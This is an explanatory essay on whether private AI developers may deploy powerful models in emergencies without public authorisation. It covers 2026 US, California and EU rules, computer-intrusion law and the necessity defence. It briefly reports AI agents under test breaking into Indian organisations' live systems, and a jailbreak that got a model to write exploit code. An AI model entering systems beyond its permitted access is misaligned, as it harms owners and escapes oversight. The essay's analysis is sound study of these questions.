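# Whether private actors may deploy powerful AI in emergencies without public authorisation

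## What is an emergency deployment without public authorisation?

An emergency deployment is the use of an AI system against a grave harm that will probably occur before anyone could get ordinary approval. It lacks public authorisation when no government body entitled to permit it has done so. Private actors are companies, other organisations or individuals that hold no public office and act under no public mandate. In practice, they are mostly AI developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because such companies have the strongest systems before anyone else can use them.

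The ethical questions are whether a private actor may ever go ahead in such a case, and what it would owe everyone else afterwards. Software security has made these questions practical. In October 2026 researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. They had found the flaws with the help of an OpenAI model. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says there is now less time to respond to such flaws. A working demonstration of an attack used to take a month or two to appear, and another month or two to reach the ready-made kits that criminals use. Daniel says the delay is now hours or days. He adds that attackers have historically exploited only five or six percent of known flaws and that nothing suggests the share is growing, so an urgent flaw is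 not automatically an emergency.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, says that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. A developer may therefore be the first to know that a remedy exists and, for a while, the only one with any idea how it could go wrong.

### Whose systems the deployment touches

A developer can use its model on its own systems, supply it to chosen defenders who agree to use it, or send it into other people's systems without their consent.

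Even use on the developer's own systems, which looks the most innocent, can harm outsiders who depend on those systems. For example, a company that finds intruders in its network might set an unreleased model to find and close the holes they came through. Scribner (2026) reported in *Black October* that governments and companies worldwide took websites offline on 21 October because of the PHP flaws. The owners were protecting their own sites, but their users still lost the service.

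A rushed repair can do more harm than a planned shutdown. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had tied a run of outages in November to hurried patches for flaws that AI had found. That explanation is disputed. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), officials had publicly connected only one of the outages, in an internal NSA communications system, to AI. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug unrelated to any attack. The risk is easy to understand without the disputed cases. Large firms used to test a patch at length before installing it, and Daniel says they no longer have the time.

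When a developer supplies a model to selected defenders, other people use it too, all of them willingly. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it withheld from general release because hackers might exploit it, and shared with selected organisations instead. The PHP work is an even clearer case of consent. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif began auditing the language with OpenAI's tools on 30 July at the request of the PHP Foundation, which supports PHP's development. The Foundation had known of an underlying flaw since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. A Calif researcher identified an exploitable vulnerability on 11 August, and OpenAI, the maintainers, security companies and government agencies then spent about two months on the repair. The Foundation could consent to an audit of its code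 and publish a corrected version, but it could not consent on PHP users' behalf to having that version installed on their systems.

Many of those people did not install it. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) cites data from the internet-scanning company Censys, which still counted 32.5 million vulnerable PHP services nearly a week after the fix came out. Owners had upgraded roughly 4.3 million services on each of two days, and then the rate fell sharply. Attackers were already using the flaws. The counts rely on version numbers that servers report about themselves, often wrongly. Figures like these make it tempting to act on other people's systems. A developer with a sufficiently capable model could in principle enter the neglected machines and repair them. That would make their owners safer, along with everyone attackers might reach through those servers, but the developer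 would be breaking into the machines to do it.

AI systems have already entered outsiders' machines without permission, though by accident and not in an emergency. Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026) reports that CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. None of the organisations noticed the intrusions, and they learned of them only because the AI companies came forward. If a developer secretly repaired a machine, its owner might be equally unaware and so have no chance to object or ask for compensation.

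A model that runs inside a company can have effects outside it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. By that definition, staff who use an unreleased model to enter a stranger's server are deploying it internally, because nobody outside the company has access to the model. But the ethics of the act depend on the fact that the server belongs to someone else.

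### Four ways to lack authorisation

Sometimes the law doesn't require a developer to get permission before deploying a model, though deploying it may still be wrong. Whether permission is required depends on current approval rules, which a developer can misread. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that, in most cases, the word "deploy" could be read to cover more than a public or commercial release. A company that uses a model only internally may therefore be mistaken in assuming it needs no permission.

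In the classic emergency, however, the developer needs permission and cannot get it in time. A claim that there is no time depends on estimates of when the harm will occur and how long the public body will take to answer. Both are easy to skew in favour of acting. The two months of work on PHP, in which government agencies took part, show that a problem can be grave and still leave time for consultation. Governments can also shorten the delay. Chatham House recommends that they prepare emergency powers in advance, with defined triggers and judicial limits. If a government has an office ready to answer within an hour, far fewer developers can truthfully claim that they had no time to ask.

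A developer may also have the time and means to ask the government for authorisation but not do so. It may have overlooked the need to ask, or it may have avoided asking because it expected a refusal. In either case, nobody can know afterwards what the government would have answered. Because the developer holds much of the relevant information, the government may also never learn that there was a decision to make.

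Finally, a public body may have refused authorisation. An official's disapproval alone is not a refusal. In spring 2026, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 organisations, for a total of about 120, and that the White House objected over security and computing capacity. Whether this opposition was a refusal depends on whether the White House was entitled to forbid the expansion.

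Acting after a real refusal is the hardest course to defend. In every other situation, the developer can at least suggest that a competent body would have agreed if asked. A refusal removes that argument and makes ratification, meaning approval by a competent public body after the act, less likely, because the body would have to reverse itself.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a deeper reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out. Raz holds that a directive from a legitimate authority replaces some of the existing considerations rather than just adding to them. Suppose a developer weighs the lives it might save by deploying against the damage it might do, and a ministry weighs the same things and refuses permission. If the ministry has legitimate authority over the matter, the developer may not go back to its own weighing and deploy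 on that basis, because the purpose of asking the ministry was to settle that question.

On Raz's account, authority depends on whether people are likely to do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow the authority than if they follow their own judgement. A developer could reply that the ministry fails this test because the developer understands its model and the ministry does not. That reply has some force on purely technical questions, but less on how much risk the public should bear, because knowing the model well gives no special insight into that. Raz also accepts that there are limits to what even a legitimate authority can rightfully order, and other philosophers deny that legitimate commands always create a duty to obey. So the argument makes acting after a refusal very hard to defend, but does not show that it is always wrong.

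### Justified, legal, legitimate, accountable

People arguing about such cases often agree on the facts but answer different questions, because "was it all right?" can mean several things.

A justified act was right, or at least permitted, in the circumstances, whereas an excused act was wrong but the agent does not deserve blame for it. Ferzan (2011) explains in *Justification and Excuse* that in criminal law both defences arise only after the defendant has admitted the offence or a court has found that the defendant committed it. To justify an act is therefore to accept that it broke a rule and, as Byrd (1987) puts it in *Wrongdoing and Attribution*, to hold that breaking the rule was the right action.

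The difference between a justification and an excuse affects what other people may do. The encyclopedia article *Excuse* illustrates this with prisoners who escape because they face violence inside. American courts began allowing them a defence in the 1970s, and the article suggests that the defence is better understood as an excuse. On a common view, guards may stop an escape that is merely excused, but it is much harder to see why they should be free to stop a justified one. A hospital technician who notices an unknown AI system rewriting the hospital's software is in much the same position as the guards.

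Legality is a separate matter of whether the law, including its exceptions and defences, permits the act. Legitimacy here means the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, describe it as the question of why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. Having this right is different from making good decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is still illegitimate. Legitimacy is also different from being trusted. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule, but people can believe this of someone who has no such right. These accounts were developed for states and need some care when applied to a company, but a company that exposes millions of people to a risk also raises the question of what gives it the right to do so.

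Accountability, as Bovens describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a frank report on what its model did is transparent, but it is not accountable in this sense if no one can question or penalise it. Accountability also concerns past conduct, so consulting people before acting may be wise but is not a form of accountability.

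An example separates these ideas. A woman smells gas coming from her neighbour's locked house. Nobody answers the door, so she breaks a window, goes in and shuts the valve. If gas was escaping and there was no gentler way to stop it, her act was justified. Its legality depends on whether local law gives her a defence for damaging property and entering a home. She has no general right to decide what happens in that house, even if this decision turns out well. She is accountable if she leaves her name and the neighbour can take her to court. If she leaves unseen, her act is still justified, but she is not accountable for it.

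Now suppose the smell came from a drain. Ferzan distinguishes objective, subjective and dual views of justification. On an objective view, justification depends only on the facts, so the woman did wrong, and her reasonable mistake can only excuse her. On a subjective view, her reasonable belief that gas was leaking can justify the act. A dual view requires both the facts and the belief. The same disagreement would arise on a far larger scale if a developer had good grounds to trust its model but the model made things worse.

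### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, a self-spreading program is disabling hospital computers and will cause 2,000 deaths if nobody acts. A private developer has an unreleased model that could repair the infected machines by entering them without their owners' consent.

| Result of deploying the model | Probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | All 2,000 deaths prevented |
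| No effect | 30% | The 2,000 deaths occur |
| Backfire | 10% | 5,000 further deaths, on top of the 2,000 |

A deployment backfires if it causes serious harm that would not otherwise have occurred. Here the model might, for example, disable equipment in hospitals that the program had never reached. The responsible ministry can answer a request for permission in 12 hours.

Parts of the story have real counterparts. In October 2026, Google said that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive data in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). Finding a flaw is a much smaller step than entering a hospital's machines to repair it. The story's precise probabilities are also invented; a real developer would have rougher estimates and reasons to doubt them.

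The case does not specify how many of the 2,000 deaths would fall within the 12 hours. If most would, the developer can say that permission could not arrive in time. If few would, and the developer deploys the model in the first hour without contacting the ministry, it had time to ask but did not. If it asks and waits, the ministry may approve the deployment, or refuse it while the program is still spreading and the model is ready to run.

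## What must a developer clear with governments today?

The ministry in the hospital case is invented, and as of December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union has an office quite like it. No general law in either place requires a developer to get a permit before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments do have narrower controls. The US Commerce Department can restrict access to a particular model by letter, EU law will require checks on certain high-risk uses, and in both places it is generally a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission. A developer may therefore be free to make some emergency deployments without authorisation, but others may need authorisation that nobody has the power to grant.

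### Voluntary review in the United States

The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government a powerful model before releasing it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Under section 3(c), agencies may not treat this part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing.

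The order provides no faster route for a model that is needed urgently. Thirty days is the maximum, so officials could finish within hours, but they have no duty to. The order also gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help operators such as rural hospitals get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. In an American version of the hospital case, the developer could ask either body to put it in touch with hospitals that wanted help. But the order gives neither body the power to let the developer into the machines of hospitals that had not agreed.

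The working details of the review are secret. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, agencies completed the framework on 1 August, and the White House previewed it to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish it. It had not done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A small developer whose model could remedy an emergency might therefore be unable to tell whether that model needed review.

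The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. Its evidence includes the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a limited preview for trusted partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch.

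Developers seem to need the same approval to supply a model to selected defenders. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in July that the administration was dictating who could have frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme now require government approval. The White House still calls participation voluntary.

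Conner works for a think tank opposed to the administration, and "licensing" overstates the legal position, because the June order does not make it an offence to release a model that officials have asked a company to hold back. A developer that went ahead in an emergency would be going against a request rather than a refusal of permission. But Conner argues that OpenAI had just watched the government turn its concerns about a competitor's model into a binding order.

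### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners for defensive security work. The government had already examined Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. People close to the matter quoted in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, said that agencies inside the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch days before its release.

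On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the same department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* gives the same figure. Each report relies on an unnamed source close to Anthropic, possibly the same person.

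The government cited national security, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics. The company worked out that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who had seen the research, also thought it revealed no unique capability that would justify such a reaction. But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, found it hard to see how anyone could consider a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable anything but serious.

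Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted that power to rest on a statute, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

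Access returned in stages. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask for. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government approved Mythos for a set of US organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. His wording describes a licence, whatever term the June order uses.

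The department did not publish the directive or name its legal basis at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the department most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to tell a company privately that some activity requires an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor sales to China, but never one this broad. The letter that ended the dispute fits this reading. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes it as ending a licence requirement for exports and "deemed" exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. This reading would also explain how the department could issue the directive ten days after the June order, because section 3(c) limits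 only what agencies may build under section 3, not powers that Congress granted elsewhere.

The government took hours to refuse and two weeks to give partial approval. The 90 minutes show that officials can decide quickly when they are alarmed, which weakens a developer's claim that asking is pointless. But a developer has little reason to expect an equally fast approval in an emergency, and it can't treat testing before launch as lasting permission.

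While the directive was in force, Anthropic's foreign engineers could not have run Mythos even to defend the company's own network. Lending it to a German hospital would have been an unlicensed export, and a wilful breach of the 2018 Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. The directive also hurt defenders. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that many allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems.

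### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises about internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, September 2026). Officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December to set deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls to prevent models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent committee of its board.

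None of these milestones involves asking the government for permission, but they could still affect a private emergency deployment. The developer in the hospital case wants its model to enter machines where nobody expects it, which is the behaviour the controls concern. The company would have to override its own safeguard against unauthorised access, and the auditor and board committee would have grounds to ask who made that decision.

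### California and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. Its main duties fall on large developers of frontier models, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by the number of casualties and the amount of damage. A developer must publish a report on each new model no later than when it makes the model available to others. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

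The duty to follow the framework matters most in an emergency. A developer doesn't need California's permission to deploy a model then, but if it has promised in its published framework to do a safety review before any major new use, it breaks state law by skipping that review, even if it does so because people are dying. A careful developer would therefore write an emergency procedure into its framework beforehand, where officials and the public could read it and object.

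SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The developer might well have to report the hospital deployment within a day if it backfired, but might have nothing to report under the statute if it succeeded and nobody was hurt, even though the developer had secretly entered thousands of machines.

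In November the state government proposed going much further when it released recommendations from a panel of experts. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened the panel after AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies. The panel recommends shortening the 15 days to 48 hours and requiring large developers to show that they can shut their models down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It also recommends that independent bodies test models throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

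UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the proposal most relevant to emergencies, a power to order an immediate shutdown. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance. This process is far closer to the one Anthropic asked for in June than to the one it got.

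California has no such power yet. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature passes them, and legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December. In late November, Governor Newsom was seeking action within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. The bill would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A floor normally leaves states free to demand more, so California could keep its own rules. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

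The California shutdown order and Conner's proposed power are both for stopping a model. A developer with an untried remedy needs an official who can legally authorise its use at short notice, and neither proposal would create such an official.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems in high-risk uses. A developer doesn't need prior approval to release a general-purpose model. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also have deadlines for the first report, such as two days if their model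 may have helped to cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, where necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models on the EU market. According to the Act's preamble, a developer's duties do not extend to a model it uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Using a model to repair other organisations' hospital systems would be unlikely to qualify for this exemption.

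High-risk uses include safety components in electricity supply and systems that sort emergency calls. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 allows an exception for emergencies. On a justified request, a national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, may authorise a particular system within its own country before the assessment is finished. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets.

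The authorisation gives the developer little more than extra time to complete the assessment. It lasts only while the assessment is under way, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the authorisation unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

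A private developer can ask for this authorisation but must wait for the answer. Article 46 lets only law-enforcement and civil protection authorities use a system before it is authorised, either for exceptional and urgent reasons of public security or against a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must apply for authorisation during the use or afterwards, without undue delay. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results and outputs. The drafters probably had in mind systems that produce information, such as matches from a face search. It is much less clear what a civil protection agency would discard after a model had rewritten a hospital's software.

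So European law accepts ratification, but only for public bodies. If the hospital case happened in Europe and the model counted as high-risk, the developer's best lawful course in the first hour would be to offer the model to the civil protection agency. The agency would decide whether to use it and have to justify that decision to the market surveillance authority.

The exception has almost no effect for now, because the assessment it waives is not yet compulsory. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

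### Entering other people's systems

A developer that satisfied every AI rule above could still go to prison for the hospital repair. The main US statute on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage one without authorisation by sending it code. Damage includes any impairment of the integrity of a program or system. Prosecutors could argue that rewriting a hospital's software without its consent counts as damage even if the new version is better, and they wouldn't have to prove a bad motive.

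The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by government agencies, but has no exception for well-meaning companies. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors to decline charges over good-faith security research, including correcting flaws, if the researcher takes care to avoid harm. Defendants can't rely on that policy in court. Trump's June order also directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. A defence of necessity might still be available at trial.

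State law adds to the risk. California has a computer-crime statute, section 502 of its Penal Code, and in November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents. If he wins, a developer that deliberately sends a model into other people's computers is unlikely to be treated more leniently than one whose agents got out by accident.

EU countries have similar offences under a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. They must criminalise intentional access "without right" that gets past a security measure, except in minor cases, as well as serious interference with systems and data. Access is without right if neither the owner nor national law permits it. An Article 46 authorisation concerns the safety of the AI system and does not give anyone the right to enter a particular hospital's network.

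The owner's consent removes most of this difficulty. A hospital could sign a contract in advance that lets a developer repair its machines during an attack, so the developer would not need to break into them.

The table sets out the position in December 2026 for the three kinds of deployment.

| Kind of deployment | United States, federal law | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use on the developer's own systems | No permit. Government review is voluntary. An export directive can bar foreign staff from the model. | No permit. The developer must follow its published framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and report critical incidents. | No permit for the model. Conformity assessment for high-risk uses from December 2027. |
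| Supply to chosen defenders who consent | No general permit. Officials reportedly expect to approve the partners. An export licence if the Commerce Department demands one. | No permit. The developer must publish a report on a new model at or before release, follow its framework and report critical incidents. | No permit for the model, but notification, risk and incident duties for the largest models. From December 2027, conformity assessment for high-risk systems or an Article 46 authorisation, which a company must have before it starts. |
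| Entry into other people's systems without consent | Generally a crime under section 1030. The exception covers government agencies only. | Generally a crime under section 502 of the Penal Code as well. | Generally a crime under national laws. Article 46 gives no right of entry. |

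## When does necessity justify breaking a rule?

Entering the hospitals' computers without permission would generally be a crime, but breaking a rule is sometimes right. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, describes a hiker trapped in high mountains by an unexpected blizzard. He finds a locked cabin, smashes a window, and for three days eats the absent owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg takes it as obvious that the hiker is justified, but thinks almost everyone would agree that he must pay for the window, the food and the furniture.

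The payment is puzzling if the hiker did nothing wrong. Feinberg explains it with a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson: acting against a right infringes it, but only doing so wrongly violates it. The hiker infringed the owner's right without violating it, and owes compensation because the right was in force the whole time. Another possible explanation is that property rights, fully spelled out, contain an exception for emergencies, so the hiker never infringed the owner's rights at all. Feinberg objects that the owner would then have no claim to compensation, only perhaps to sympathy or charity.

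Feinberg's explanation makes the hiker's debt depend on what the owner lost, whoever benefited. That seems better than the alternative a sceptic could offer, that she owes him because she used up his goods to save herself. If a passer-by had broken the window to shelter an injured stranger, the owner would have lost just as much, although he might fairly send the bill to the stranger. On the sceptic's view, a developer that repaired hospital computers for free and gained nothing might owe nothing.

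### The lesser-evil argument

Applied to a developer, the hiker's reasoning runs as follows.

1. A grave harm will probably befall people unless someone prevents it.
2. Deploying the model has a real chance of preventing it.
3. No lawful or less harmful course would do as well in the time available.
4. The harm that deployment may cause, including any backfire, is clearly smaller than the harm it may prevent.
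5. When all this is true, an actor may infringe the rights and break the rules that stand in the way, unless they are of a kind that necessity cannot override.
6. So the developer may deploy the model without public authorisation.

On the stated odds, deploying the model in the hospital case lowers the expected number of deaths from 2,000 to 1,300. That satisfies the comparison of harms if a death the developer causes counts the same as one it fails to prevent, but many people deny that the two count the same.

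The claim that nothing else would do as well is weaker. The developer should compare acting now with asking first, not with never acting. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 deaths would occur during the 12 hours the ministry needs, and that the ministry then says yes. With a 60% chance of success, waiting would lead to 180 more deaths on average, a terrible loss but far smaller than 2,000. If hospital engineers used those hours to reduce the chance of a backfire from 10% to 6%, they would save 200 lives on average, which would more than make up for the delay. But if 1,500 people would die in the first 12 hours, no plausible improvement would make up for the delay.

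The hospitals' innocence matters too. *Justifying Harm* (Rodin, 2011) examines both lesser-evil justifications and those based on liability, where the person harmed has lost some protection through their own conduct. A developer that disabled only the attackers' servers could argue that the attackers had made themselves liable. The hospitals have attacked no one, and though some may have neglected their updates, it would be harsh to treat a late update as giving up the right to keep strangers out of their systems.

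### The criminal defence

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to copy, turns this reasoning into a defence. Section 3.02, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Justification*, covers conduct that the actor believes necessary to avoid an evil to himself or another person. That evil must be greater than the one the broken law aims to prevent. The defence fails if the law already has an exception or defence for the specific situation, or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the necessity defence.

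According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the judge or jury decides which harm was the lesser. A developer could therefore tell the court what it believed about the attack, but the court would decide how much a hospital's control of its network is worth. The Code's wording does help a developer whose reasonable gamble failed. It compares the evil the actor "sought" to avoid with the evil the law seeks to prevent, so the 5,000 deaths from a backfire would not automatically defeat the defence.

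The rule about existing exceptions is more troublesome. A prosecutor could argue that Congress already dealt with protective intrusions when it exempted government agencies' work from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The developer would answer that the exemption concerns police and intelligence work and doesn't address rescue by anyone else.

Some states require more than the Model Penal Code does. The Hawaii State Legislature's *§703-302 Choice of evils* requires the harm to be imminent. Delaware's version, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Justification*, requires that the injury be about to occur through no fault of the defendant, and that the need to avoid it clearly outweigh the harm of the offence by ordinary standards of intelligence and morality. An emergency in which patients will die tonight meets the imminence requirement, but a developer's forecast that some system will become dangerous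 next year does not.

Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* documents that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the necessity defence, and that the states with a version restrict it heavily. The Code's fame among scholars can therefore give a misleading impression of how widely the defence is available. Courts in some states without a statute recognise necessity under the common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case. The defence would be least certain if the developer faced a federal intrusion charge.

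Germany's general rule, section 34 of its *Criminal Code* (1998), justifies an act that averts a present danger to life, liberty, property or another legal interest if nothing else could avert it. The protected interest must substantially outweigh the one interfered with. The act must also be an "adequate means", which German lawyers commonly take to mean that people may not bypass a procedure the law provides for that specific danger. In the hospital case, a developer that never called the ministry would probably fail this last test, unless an answer in 12 hours would have come too late.

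Section 35 excuses some people whose acts section 34 does not justify, but only if they acted to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them. A father who broke into the hospital network to keep his daughter's ventilator running might have that excuse. The developer is protecting strangers, so it must show that its act was justified.

### Killing an innocent person

Neither section states whether necessity can justify killing. In 1884 an English court held that it could not. LegalFly's *R v. Dudley and Stephens (1884)* recounts how four men drifted in an open boat for about 20 days after the yacht *Mignonette* sank. The captain, Dudley, and his companion Stephens then killed the dying cabin boy, Richard Parker, and ate his body. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence and they served six months.

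In the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge accepted that the men adrift at sea would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy. He still refused the necessity defence, partly because it would leave the decision to the person who stood to profit. "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" he asked. He also doubted that the killing was necessary, since a ship might have picked the men up the next day or might never have come, and in either case the boy's death would have been useless.

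In the hospital repair, the developer would expose many people to a risk and hope that none of them died, whereas Dudley and Stephens chose a victim and made certain of his death. The official commentary to the Model Penal Code accepts even some foreseen killing, such as when a man breaches a dike and floods a farm, with the people on it, because nothing else will save a whole town. German law is stricter about weighing some lives against others. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to save more people on the ground.

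The developer's position would be much closer to Dudley's if it knew that the repair would shut down the ventilators in one particular ward. It would then be choosing who dies, and a necessity defence would be unlikely to succeed in English law. Coleridge's worry about self-interested judges also applies to the original case. The developer's staff are not starving, as Dudley was, but they would estimate the chance of a backfire while their company stood to gain customers and prestige from a famous rescue.

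### Where the legislature has already decided

The necessity defence is strongest when lawmakers did not foresee the situation, and very weak when they considered the conflict and chose a side. The leading American authority is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001). California voters had allowed seriously ill patients to use marijuana on a doctor's recommendation, but federal law still banned it. A non-profit cooperative in Oakland kept supplying its members despite an injunction, arguing that they medically needed the drug.

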